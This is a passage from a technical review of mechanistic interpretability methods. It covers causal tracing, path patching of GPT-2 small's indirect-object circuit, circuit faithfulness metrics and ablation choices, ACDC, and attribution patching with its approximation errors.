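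The researchers suspect that noise disrupts the model's usual mechanisms, and offer tentative evidence from another task. In sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", certain attention heads in GPT-2 small give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. When the researchers changed the second "John" to "Mary", these heads attended to "John", which was now the correct answer. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads divided their attention between the names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally guide this choice repaired the behaviour much better after the name swap than after the noise.

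Zhang and Nanda stop short of calling the noise results illusory, and noise doesn't always produce the sharper peak. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, the effects were up to four times as concentrated with swapped numbers as with noise. On factual prompts, some of the difference may arise because noise removes more information. The peak would then correctly show which layers process the subject at all, rather than which layers distinguish one landmark from another.

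The choice of output measure also affects the result. Zhang and Nanda compared token positions by adding up the effects over all layers and dividing the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A ratio below 1 means the middle tokens had the larger effect. Meng and colleagues' finding about the last subject token holds with noise and probability, the pairing they used, but reverses with noise and the logit difference. This weakens the traces as evidence that the token has a special role, although the editing results still support that role.

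Restoring a window of layers also makes the effects look more localised than they are. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP layers one at a time, summed the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the sums with the effects of restoring the same layers together. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the joint peak was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The single-layer effects had only a weak peak, around layer 15. Restoring layers together may have a larger effect because it blocks corrupted information from passing between them, or because the layers compute something together that none of them computes alone. In either case, the effect should be attributed to the whole window rather than to the layer at its centre.

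Restoring a window of layers can also move the peak, because part of a window near the bottom of the network falls outside the model. Hase and colleagues note that in GPT-J, a ten-layer window assigned to layer 1 restores only layers 1 to 5, while one assigned to layer 5 restores layers 1 to 10. Wide windows therefore give layer 5 an advantage over the layers just below it. When Hase and colleagues narrowed the window, many of the peaks moved towards the ends of the model.

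### Choosing layers to edit in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use causal tracing to decide where to edit. *Moir* (2026) introduces an editing method and reports traces for base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. The method edits the six adjacent layers with the largest combined effect in each. The peak was at layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 11 in OLMo2-7B. In Qwen3 it moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, so a base model's trace may not apply to its instruction-tuned version. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach from single facts to rules. In GPT-J, the effects peaked at layers 2 to 4 for a rule's formula and its description in words, and at layers 13 to 15 for instances of the rule. The method therefore edits instances at different layers from formulas and descriptions.

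Two recent comparisons give tracing some support. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), which studies models that take speech as input, found that edits were more effective and more specific at layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. The best place to edit was again the last word of the subject for text, but the first word for audio, where the tracing effect was also larger. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of choosing layers in Gemma3, a model that also accepts images. Edits succeeded 95.2% of the time at layers chosen by tracing, 94.8% at the last three layers and 96.0% at layers chosen separately for each input. Tracing had a clearer advantage over the last three layers on a stricter test of generalisation (75.0% against 70.9%), but did worse on the matching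 test of whether unrelated knowledge stayed intact (17.4% against 19.8%). Both studies compare sets of layers or positions, so they don't overturn the fact-by-fact result of Hase and colleagues.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compare traces with edits more directly. Masked diffusion models fill in hidden tokens over several rounds, using the text on both sides, so they might recall facts differently from models that write from left to right. Park and Jo traced two models of each kind, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In all four, they found the familiar early site, with MLP layers dominant at the last subject token, though it was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. They then edited 500 facts at various tokens and layers. In the diffusion models, edits worked best at the last subject token and in early-to-middle layers,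 but this range of layers only partly overlapped with the traced one, so they chose the layers for their main experiments by measuring edit success directly. As a similar check, *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used tracing to choose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B and also edited the same 1,000 facts in eight candidate ranges.

The layer that causal tracing identifies for a fact can depend on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring these methods, traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to a peak at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Two phrasings about the Space Needle gave layers 18 and 14. These are only a handful of examples, and the phrasings differ in more than style, since the second Eiffel Tower prompt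 explicitly asks for a city. Still, the variation creates a practical difficulty for a method like ROME, which has to write the fact into one layer whatever wording a user chooses later.

Causal tracing is a reasonable guide to the broad region where edits tend to work, especially in an unfamiliar model. Nobody has yet shown that it identifies the best layer for a given fact, and testing edits at several layers is more informative when that is practical.

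### Unlearning and the value of the right location

Unlearning is a harder test of localization than editing, because an edit can override a fact regardless of where it is stored, while deleting the fact requires changing the weights that hold it. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examined methods that identify the parameters responsible for some knowledge and then change only those. These methods assume that modifying the identified parameters removes the knowledge effectively, and controlled experiments showed that this assumption does not hold.

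The way researchers choose components can still make a large difference to editing and unlearning. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compares components chosen by causal tracing and by attribution patching with MLP layers that earlier studies had identified as looking up facts about a subject. It makes this comparison because tracing also selects components that only extract a fact after the lookup. If unlearning disables only those, the fact remains in the residual stream, where another route might recover it. The paper reports a "stark difference" in the robustness of edits and unlearning between localisation methods.

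All these studies face the difficulty that nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so checking one localisation method against another shows only whether the two agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this by choosing the location in advance. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, and let the details of each group of people change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied unlearning methods to try to remove some of the details and checked which weights had changed.

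Their precision score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right set shows more sign of targeted change than one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. On removing email addresses from the smaller model, none of the three existing methods did much better than chance. The highest score was 0.515, for the gradient-based method SimNPO. A simple method that was given the true locations scored 0.915. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on other people's details to see whether the deleted addresses would come back. The method with the true locations leaked the fewest addresses.

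These results are weak evidence about causal tracing itself. One of the three methods edits the early-to-middle MLP layers recommended in earlier tracing studies, but Boglioni and colleagues ran no traces on their own models. They also scattered the information over individual weights throughout most of the network, a pattern that a method selecting whole layers could hardly find. The results are better evidence that knowing the right location helps, although for numerical details such as phone numbers, SimNPO resisted the recovery attempt equally well without information about their location.

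## Circuits and the choices that change a patching result, 2022 to 2024

Causal tracing points to a region of the network but does not show how the components there pass information to one another. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to follow a whole computation, from prompt to answer, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The circuit they described became the standard test case for patching methods. Other researchers then used it to test how much a patching result depends on the experimenter's choices, such as which way to patch, how to score the output, and what to replace a removed activation with.

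### A circuit for choosing between two names

The task is to finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the hospital, John gave a snack to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name on 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. The average logit difference was 3.56, equivalent to odds of about 35 to 1.

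A person could find the right name in three steps: list the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small does much the same with 26 of its 144 attention heads, which they sort into seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Token after the first "John" | Record that the token before was "John" |
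| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Second "John" | Find the first "John" and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | Second "John" | Signal the repeat too, using the previous-token heads' record |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Last token | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Last token | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Last token | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
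| Backup name movers | 8 | Last token | Take over if the name movers fail |

Ordinary activation patching could not have produced this diagram. If patching head A changes the answer, A may have affected the output itself, or it may have changed the input of a later head B that did. To separate these cases, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which measures the effect of one component (the sender) on another (the receiver):

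1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the hospital, Naomi gave a snack to". Store the activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again. Give the sender its activation from the altered prompt, and hold every other attention head at its original activation.
3. Record the input that the receiver would get in this run.
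4. Run the original prompt a last time and change only the receiver's input, setting it to the recorded value. Let everything after the receiver compute as usual, and measure the logit difference.

Step 2 blocks every route through another attention head but leaves routes through MLP layers open, so a "direct" effect here includes any changes those layers make to the signal.

The researchers worked backwards from the output. With the logits as the receiver, they found three heads in the last layers that clearly helped the right answer, the name movers, and two that hurt it, the negative name movers. They then made the name movers' queries the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads. Using the values of those heads as the receiver, they found duplicate-token and induction heads, and using the induction heads' keys, they found the previous-token heads.

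Path patching shows which heads affect which others, but not what they compute, so Wang and colleagues tested the proposed roles separately. They checked whether the name movers copy names in general by calculating what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

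They also tested whether the S-inhibition heads identify the name to avoid by passing on the name itself or the position where it first appeared. They built prompts that varied the two separately and patched the heads' outputs from those prompts into the original run.

| Position information | Name information | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.55 |
| Original | Random name | 2.45 |
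| Reversed | Original | −0.99 |
| Reversed | Reversed | −3.16 |

Reversing the position alone made the model prefer "John". The step "discard any name that appears twice" therefore describes the result correctly, but GPT-2 small does this mainly by ignoring a position in the sentence.

Wang and colleagues also tested this account on new prompts. If the model relies on detecting repeats, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. With a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" added in the middle, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another sentence about "John" instead brought the figure to 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of this attack without knowing the circuit.

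### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues ablated every attention head outside it and measured the average logit difference, written F below. M is the full model, C is the circuit, and K is a set of heads in the circuit. They proposed three criteria:

- Faithfulness: the circuit should do the task about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
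- Completeness: the two should still match after the same heads are missing from both, so |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every choice of K.
- Minimality: every head v should matter in some setting, so for some K, removing v as well as K should change F(C without K).

The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, which is a faithfulness of 87%. The researchers left the MLP layers intact, so this figure reflects the combined effect of the 26 heads and the MLPs. When they ablated every MLP layer except the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1.

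The completeness criterion exists because a faithful circuit can omit a duplicate mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms, either of which gives the right answer. A circuit containing only one of them is faithful. But if a researcher removes that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still gives the right answer through the other mechanism.

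The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. Randomly chosen sets and whole groups of heads gave small differences. A search that added heads one at a time to maximize the difference reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. The worst sets, which the researchers could not interpret, mixed heads from several groups.

The circuit passed the minimality test, but the test is lenient because the researcher may choose K separately for each head. Two of the backup heads changed the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after the name movers and negative heads had been removed. That change is about 1% of the model's original score.

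A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no negative or backup heads, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference. It scored better than the full circuit on faithfulness but was clearly less complete in the tests with random sets and whole groups. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that a circuit can match the model's score by leaving out some of the heads that help and all of those that hurt. They call this an unsolved problem.

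### Noising and denoising

The example of duplicate mechanisms also shows why the direction of a patch matters. In denoising, a researcher puts clean activations into the corrupted run and looks for what restores the right answer. In noising, the researcher puts corrupted activations into the clean run and looks for what destroys it. Take again two heads, A and B, that feed a later component. Noising reverses the pattern that denoising gives:

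| Model | Noise A only | Noise both | Denoise A only | Denoise both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head suffices (OR gate) | No change | Answer lost | Answer restored | Answer restored |
| Both heads are necessary (AND gate) | Answer lost | Answer lost | No change | Answer restored |

Someone who patched one head at a time would wrongly conclude that neither head matters if they used noising on the OR gate or denoising on the AND gate.

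Denoising tests whether a clean activation is sufficient to restore the answer in the corrupted run, and noising tests whether it is necessary for the answer in the clean run. An activation can pass either test without passing the other, and a null result from one is weak evidence until the researcher has tried the other.

Sufficiency is also easy to overinterpret, because denoising can identify components that the signal must pass through while missing those that produced it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Denoising the neuron fully restores the answer, because the neuron's clean activation already includes the head's contribution. Noising identifies both the head and the neuron.

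The same asymmetry applies to testing a whole circuit. If a researcher restores the circuit's activations in a corrupted run, clean information can pass from them to components outside the circuit and reach the output that way. Noising everything outside the circuit is a stricter test, because clean information can then reach the output only through the circuit.

The choice of which word to corrupt also affects which heads patching finds. Zhang and Nanda used denoising to look for heads in the indirect-object circuit, counting a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary" and measured the logit difference, they found three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they replaced "Mary" and the first "John" with random names, they found all three name movers and no S-inhibition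 heads. The first change mainly affects which name is repeated, while the second affects what the names are.

On the greater-than task, adding noise gave different results from swapping words. GPT-2 small is given a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 45. Using the logit difference, Zhang and Nanda found five helpful heads with each kind of corruption, but only three heads were in both sets. Adding noise also identified three apparently harmful heads that swapping words did not. The swap results agreed better with earlier studies of the task.

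### Which output to measure

Two measures can give conflicting results for the same patch and prompts. Suppose one head makes names in general more likely, and ablating it lowers the logits of "Mary" and "John" by 1.1 each but leaves the other logits unchanged.

| Measure | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Mary" | 40% | 20% |
| Log-probability of "Mary" | −0.92 | −1.61 |
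| Probability of "John" | 10% | 5% |
| Probability of "the" | 15% | 22.5% |
| Most likely token | "Mary" | "the" |
| Logit difference, "Mary" minus "John" | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The head is important when measured by probability or accuracy, but it has no effect on logit difference. Both conclusions are correct, because the head helps the model say "Mary" but does not help it choose between Mary and John.

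Results for the actual model differ in a similar way. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the other name on 99.3% of sentences, but the right name's average probability is only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7% on the task, probably because the right name had to be more likely than every other token.

Zhang and Nanda advise against using probability as the metric because it can hide components that make the correct answer less likely. In the run where "Mary" replaced the second "John", the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching one of the two negative name movers lowered it by 0.022, just short of the detection threshold. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and neither negative head was detectable.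 The logit difference revealed both heads in both cases.

The same contribution can also change a probability by very different amounts, depending on the starting point. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Log-probability avoids much of this problem, but it hardly changes once the answer is nearly certain. Accuracy changes only when the top answer does, so it can attribute the whole effect to whichever component happens to change that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when measures disagree, but recommend computing several, since this takes little extra computation.

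### What to put in place of a removed activation

Researchers usually replace an activation with zero (zero ablation), its average over a collection of prompts (mean ablation) or its value on another prompt (resample ablation, the same operation as noising).

Zero is an arbitrary value for most components, since later layers may rely on the average activation as a constant. Mean ablation keeps what is constant across the averaged inputs and removes what varies. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging over ordinary sentences from the task would have kept the information that a name appears twice, because that is true of every such sentence.

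Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how much such choices affect a circuit's score. They list six: the size of the components, whether to ablate whole components or the connections between them, the replacement value, the token positions, the direction of the patch, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it. No two of the seven earlier studies they compare made the same choice on all six.

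They then re-scored the indirect-object circuit, ablating edges as well as whole heads. An edge is one component's contribution to the input of one later component. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating whole heads.

| Change to the test | Effect on the 87% score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
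| Treat all token positions alike | Lower |
| Average over more prompts for the mean ablation | Higher |
| Use only prompts that begin with the repeated name | Higher than for prompts that begin with the other name |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

With edge ablation at the circuit's own token positions, the median score was well above 100%, which means that the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does. The circuit has therefore left something out. This is a problem for Wang and colleagues' hypothesis because, according to Miller and colleagues, this test represents it best.

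The choice in the last row of the table can change the score enormously. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. The circuit keeps 85% of the model's average logit difference, but averaging the percentages for the two prompts (75% and 500%) gives 288%. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores also varied widely among less extreme prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

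Resample ablation can also insert wrong information as well as remove information. When Pythia-2.8B had to name an athlete's sport from three options, mean-ablating the whole model gave about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Resampling it gave 0%, because the replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport. A circuit that scores badly under resampling may be missing components, or it may be too weak to outweigh the wrong answer carried by the replacement activations.

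Miller and colleagues argue that some of these disagreements have no neutral solution because "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." One of their examples is a Tracr model, a tiny transformer compiled from a known program rather than trained. It computes what share of the letters so far are x's, and one of its edges carries only the letters' positions. Those positions are the same for every input, so resampling leaves the edge unchanged and makes it appear irrelevant. Zero ablation erases the positions and breaks the model. Whether the edge belongs to the circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

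This weakens the claim that a circuit is 87% faithful, but the score still has meaning. A researcher who reports the ablation, the prompts and the formula makes a specific claim that others can check. Some choices also have a right answer. Miller and colleagues recommend edge ablation for a circuit defined by its edges, and position-by-position ablation for one defined by positions.

### Automated search

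Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, through many rounds of patching. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with all the edges in the model and works from the output back to the input:

1. Take one edge and replace what it carries with its value on a corrupted prompt.
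2. Measure how much further the output moves from that of the full model.
3. If the change is below a threshold, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Go on to the next edge, keeping all earlier removals in place.

The distance in step 2 is the KL divergence. For each token in the vocabulary, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the full model's probability to the reduced model's, then averages these logarithms using the full model's probabilities as weights. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Conmy and colleagues preferred it to the logit difference because a search that maximises the logit difference can find circuits that favour the correct answer more strongly than the full model does. In one experiment, such circuits reached logit differences above 15.

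The search treats GPT-2 small as a graph with about 32,000 edges and tests each edge separately. A simplified search on the indirect-object task took 8 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, but searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so run time rises quickly in larger models. Edge attribution patching was developed to shorten the search by estimating every edge's effect from gradients.

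On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On the indirect-object task, one search recovered nine heads, all among the 26 in the original circuit, but missed the negative name movers. A search with a lower threshold kept 443 edges and found them, along with many heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. Comparing the two circuits cannot show whether ACDC was wrong to include those extra heads or Wang and colleagues missed them, and Conmy and colleagues warn that the circuits found by hand are not fully reliable.

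They scored each search by how well it separated the edges of a known circuit from the rest. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is what random ordering would give.

| Task | ACDC with corrupted activations | ACDC with zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Greater-than | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Completing Python documentation | 0.98 | 0.91 |
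| Tracr: share of x's | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Tracr: reversing a list | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Corrupted activations worked better on the language models, but zero ablation gave perfect results on the Tracr programs. Miller and colleagues traced the failures on the Tracr programs to the ground-truth circuits used for scoring, which included edges that matter only under zero ablation. When they scored the searches against the edges that matter under resampling, ACDC and two other automated methods recovered both circuits perfectly.

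ACDC's difficulty with OR gates is more serious. Conmy and colleagues built a toy model in which either of two heads is enough to produce the right output. ACDC removed the first head it tested, because the second was still enough, and then had to keep the second. The resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete, and which head it includes depends on the order of testing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) attributes incomplete circuits to OR gates in general and combines noising with denoising during the search to recover the missing inputs.

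### What researchers kept in 2025 and 2026

Wang's three criteria are still in use, but the same names now cover different calculations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures faithfulness as a fraction of the gap between the full model and a fully ablated one:

faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the ablated model 2, this gives 50%, while the older formula gives 75%. The paper tests completeness by ablating the whole circuit and checking that the rest of the model does no better than a fully ablated model. This is the case of Wang's criterion where K is the entire circuit. It takes much less computation than searching through subsets, but it would not find the mixed sets of heads that showed that the indirect-object circuit was incomplete.

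The new formula can also overstate a circuit's faithfulness if its two ablations do not match. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests a set of MLP neurons by mean-ablating the other neurons from layer 16 onwards, leaving all attention heads and earlier layers intact, but its baseline ablates every attention head and MLP neuron. An empty set of neurons could therefore score above zero, because the intact parts of the model would still contribute to the answer.

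*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures faithfulness by KL divergence, sufficiency by the circuit's accuracy, necessity by the accuracy of the model without the circuit, and minimality by the share of edges kept. It also compares each circuit with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, an early step towards statistical tests.

Researchers now also treat the choice of corrupted prompt as part of the task. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, pairs each original prompt with a fixed corrupted one so that different methods face the same test. It cites Miller and colleagues for the view that this choice largely defines the task.

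There is still no standard ablation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that resampling made good scores easier to get but led to unsatisfying circuits, while mean ablation gave much more complete ones. Other studies repeat their main tests with a second ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation, then checks the results with mean ablation. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model has to infer from examples that every sum should be one too high. Ablating the heads behind this behaviour returned the model to ordinary addition on every test problem, whether the researchers used zeros, averages or activations chosen for each problem. Such agreement is good evidence that the result does not depend on the replacement value.

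*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to languages with little training data, found less agreement. It used mean ablation for its main results and zero ablation as a check, and faithfulness varied more under zero ablation. In Llama-3B, a comparison set of heads scored high on faithfulness when all other heads were set to zero, but removing the comparison set did far less damage than removing the proposed circuit. The paper suggests that other heads can do the same work, or that zeroing them removed interference. A high faithfulness score alone therefore did not show that the model relied on the heads being tested.

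## Attribution patching and its errors, since 2023

ACDC automated the search for a circuit, but like any exact method it still needed a separate run for every edge it tested. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating the effects from gradients instead. This takes two forward passes, one on the clean prompt and one on the corrupted prompt, and a backward pass that calculates how fast the output score changes with each activation. The total stays at three passes however many components a researcher compares.

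A backward pass costs about as much as two forward passes, so the whole estimate costs about as much as four runs.

| Effects to find | Exact patching | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|
| 144 heads of GPT-2 small, one pair of prompts | 146 runs | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass (about 4 runs) |
| The same heads, 100 pairs | 14,600 runs | 200 forward passes and 100 backward passes (about 400 runs) |
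| 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL at each of 100 tokens, one pair | About 120,000 runs | About 4 runs |

The last row is Nanda's own example, in which attribution patching reduces compute 30,000-fold. The reduction is small for whole layers and short prompts, so there is little reason to accept an estimate there instead of running activation patching.

### Gradient times change

Let M(a) be the output score as a function of one component's activation a, with the prompt and weights held fixed. A patch replaces a with a + δ, where δ is the component's activation in the other run minus a, so the exact effect is M(a + δ) − M(a).

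Over a short enough distance, a smooth curve is close to a straight line, so the change in M is roughly its slope times the distance:

estimate = (gradient of M at a) · δ

An activation is usually a vector, and the dot means multiplying each entry's gradient by that entry's change and adding up the products. If a head's output had two entries with gradients of 0.5 and −1, and the patch changed the entries by 4 and 1, the estimate would be 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1. The backward pass gives every gradient and the two forward passes give every δ, so each further component takes only this multiplication and addition.

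The gradient has to come from the run that receives the patch, which is the corrupted run for denoising and the clean run for noising.

Because the method treats the model as linear, its estimates add up, unlike exact effects. The estimate for a layer's whole attention output equals the sum of the estimates for its heads. This makes the estimates easy to work with, but they can't reveal components that work together. Suppose the score is the product of two activations, A × B, and both are 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. In the corrupted run, each gradient is 0 because changing one activation does nothing while the other is 0. The estimate for patching both is therefore also 0, although the joint patch raises the score from 0 to 1.

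### How a straight line misses

If the score is M(a) = a + a²/2 and a patch moves a from 0 to 2, the score rises from 0 to 4, so the exact effect is 4. The slope at a is 1 + a, which is 1 at the starting point, so attribution patching estimates the effect as 1 × 2 = 2, half the exact effect. The error comes from the function's curvature. The second-order term of the Taylor expansion is half the second derivative times the square of the change in a, or ½ × 1 × 2² = 2, which is exactly the missing amount.

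Patching in the other direction, from 2 to 0, the exact effect is −4. The slope at the new starting point is 3, so the estimate is 3 × (−2) = −6. This estimate is too large in size because of the same bend that made the earlier one too small. A researcher who uses attribution patching to compare denoising with noising may therefore find a difference that exact patching would not show.

Attention can produce much larger errors. A head turns its query-key scores into attention weights with a softmax. With two tokens, the weight on one of them is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is its score minus the other's. At s = 10 the weight is 0.99995 and the slope of the curve is about 0.000045. If a patch lowers s to 0, the weight falls to 0.5, a change of about −0.5. Attribution patching estimates the change as 0.000045 × (−10), or −0.00045, which is about 1,100 times too small. The curve is nearly flat whenever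 a head puts almost all its weight on one token, so attribution patching can miss a query or key that determines which token the head attends to.

Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations such as head outputs but bad for the residual stream, where a patch changes much more at once. He regarded the method as a way to generate hypotheses for more rigorous tests. For that purpose, overlooking an important component is worse than overrating an unimportant one, because a researcher will check the high estimates anyway.

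### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison of attribution patching with other faster alternatives to activation patching. Their main concern was components that attribution patching misses. They noted that a 1,024-token prompt in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch, too many to measure individually. They identified two causes of estimates that are far too low and offered a correction for each, calling the corrected method AtP\*.

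One cause is the flat softmax, so their correction recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the model. In the example above, it would multiply the actual change in weight, −0.5, by the gradient of the score with respect to that weight. Doing this for all queries and keys together adds less compute than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and an opposing indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the exact effect is +0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, ten times too small. The correction, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recalculates every estimate, and averages their absolute values. If a single later layer of a 12-layer model carried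 the whole indirect effect, the average would be 0.10. It matches the exact effect only by coincidence, but the component would no longer rank near the bottom. GradDrop needs a backward pass for every layer.

To compare methods, Kramár and colleagues ranked components by each method's estimates, patched them exactly in that order, and counted the runs needed to find those with the largest exact effects. They used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching did better than all the alternatives they tried, such as patching random groups of components. It did only somewhat worse on two unrelated snippets of text than on carefully matched prompts. For attention in the 12-billion-parameter model, the softmax correction produced most of the further improvement.

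The evidence for GradDrop is weaker. In that model, the three neurons with the worst misses that GradDrop repaired had direct effects of 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effect. The first two figures fit cancellation between direct and indirect effects, but the third neuron had no direct effect to cancel. GradDrop also helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. For neurons in that setting, Kramár and colleagues recommend the plain method. All of these results concern the ranking of components. The study did not test how close the estimated effect sizes are to the exact ones.

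### Gradients from several points along the way

Another way to handle flat gradients is to take the gradient at more than one point. Integrated gradients, a 2017 method for finding which parts of an input matter, averages the gradient along the straight line between two inputs. In the example M(a) = a + a²/2, the slope rises steadily from 1 to 3 as a goes from 0 to 2. Multiplying the average slope, 2, by the change in a, also 2, gives the exact effect of 4. With five points, at 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, the average slope is 1.8 and the estimate is 3.6.

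Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov's *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) combines this idea with edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects of edges instead of whole components. For an edge, δ is the change in the sender's output, and the gradient is taken at the receiver's input. The plain version scores every edge with the usual three passes. The new version blends the starting vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts in five proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. Averaging helps with flat regions and also lets researchers use the KL divergence from the original output as the score. The plain version can't use this score because the divergence is at its minimum of zero in the unpatched run, so its gradient there is also zero.

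Hanna and colleagues then built circuits from the highest-scoring edges and tested their faithfulness on six tasks. On each task, the circuits from averaged gradients were at least as faithful as those from plain gradients. The plain method failed worst on subject-verb agreement, where its circuits recovered none of the model's behaviour until they had 1,000 edges. It had scored the edge from the starting vectors to the first MLP layer too low, and little else works without that edge. On the indirect-object task, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when scored by logit difference, while circuits chosen by exact effects quickly passed 0.8.

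Averaging the gradients gives better results, but Hanna and colleagues found that it does not bring the scores consistently closer to the exact effects. Any difference in average error between the two methods was tiny compared with the errors themselves. The averaged scores did correlate more strongly with the exact effects (above 0.8 on every task), and their top 50 or so edges overlapped more with the exact top edges. But over all edges, the plain method's ranking agreed better with the exact one. The new method seems to succeed by getting a few indispensable edges right.

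Part of the reason may be that blending the prompts measures a different effect from an exact patch. An exact patch changes one activation and leaves the others in their original state. Blending changes every activation at once, so the gradient for one edge also reflects changes in all the others. Averaging gradients while changing only one component would recover that component's exact effect, given enough points, but it requires separate passes for each component, so the estimate would no longer be fast.

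The results also show that a circuit's faithfulness is a poor test of the estimates used to find it. On a task that requires the model to name a category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"), averaged gradients with KL divergence gave a more faithful circuit than the exact effects did. Hanna and colleagues warn that this more faithful circuit may have left out important components that work against the right answer. Overlap with a known circuit is no more reliable as a test. The smallest plain-gradient circuit to include 90% of the components in the hand-built indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness of zero.

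### Replacing the gradient

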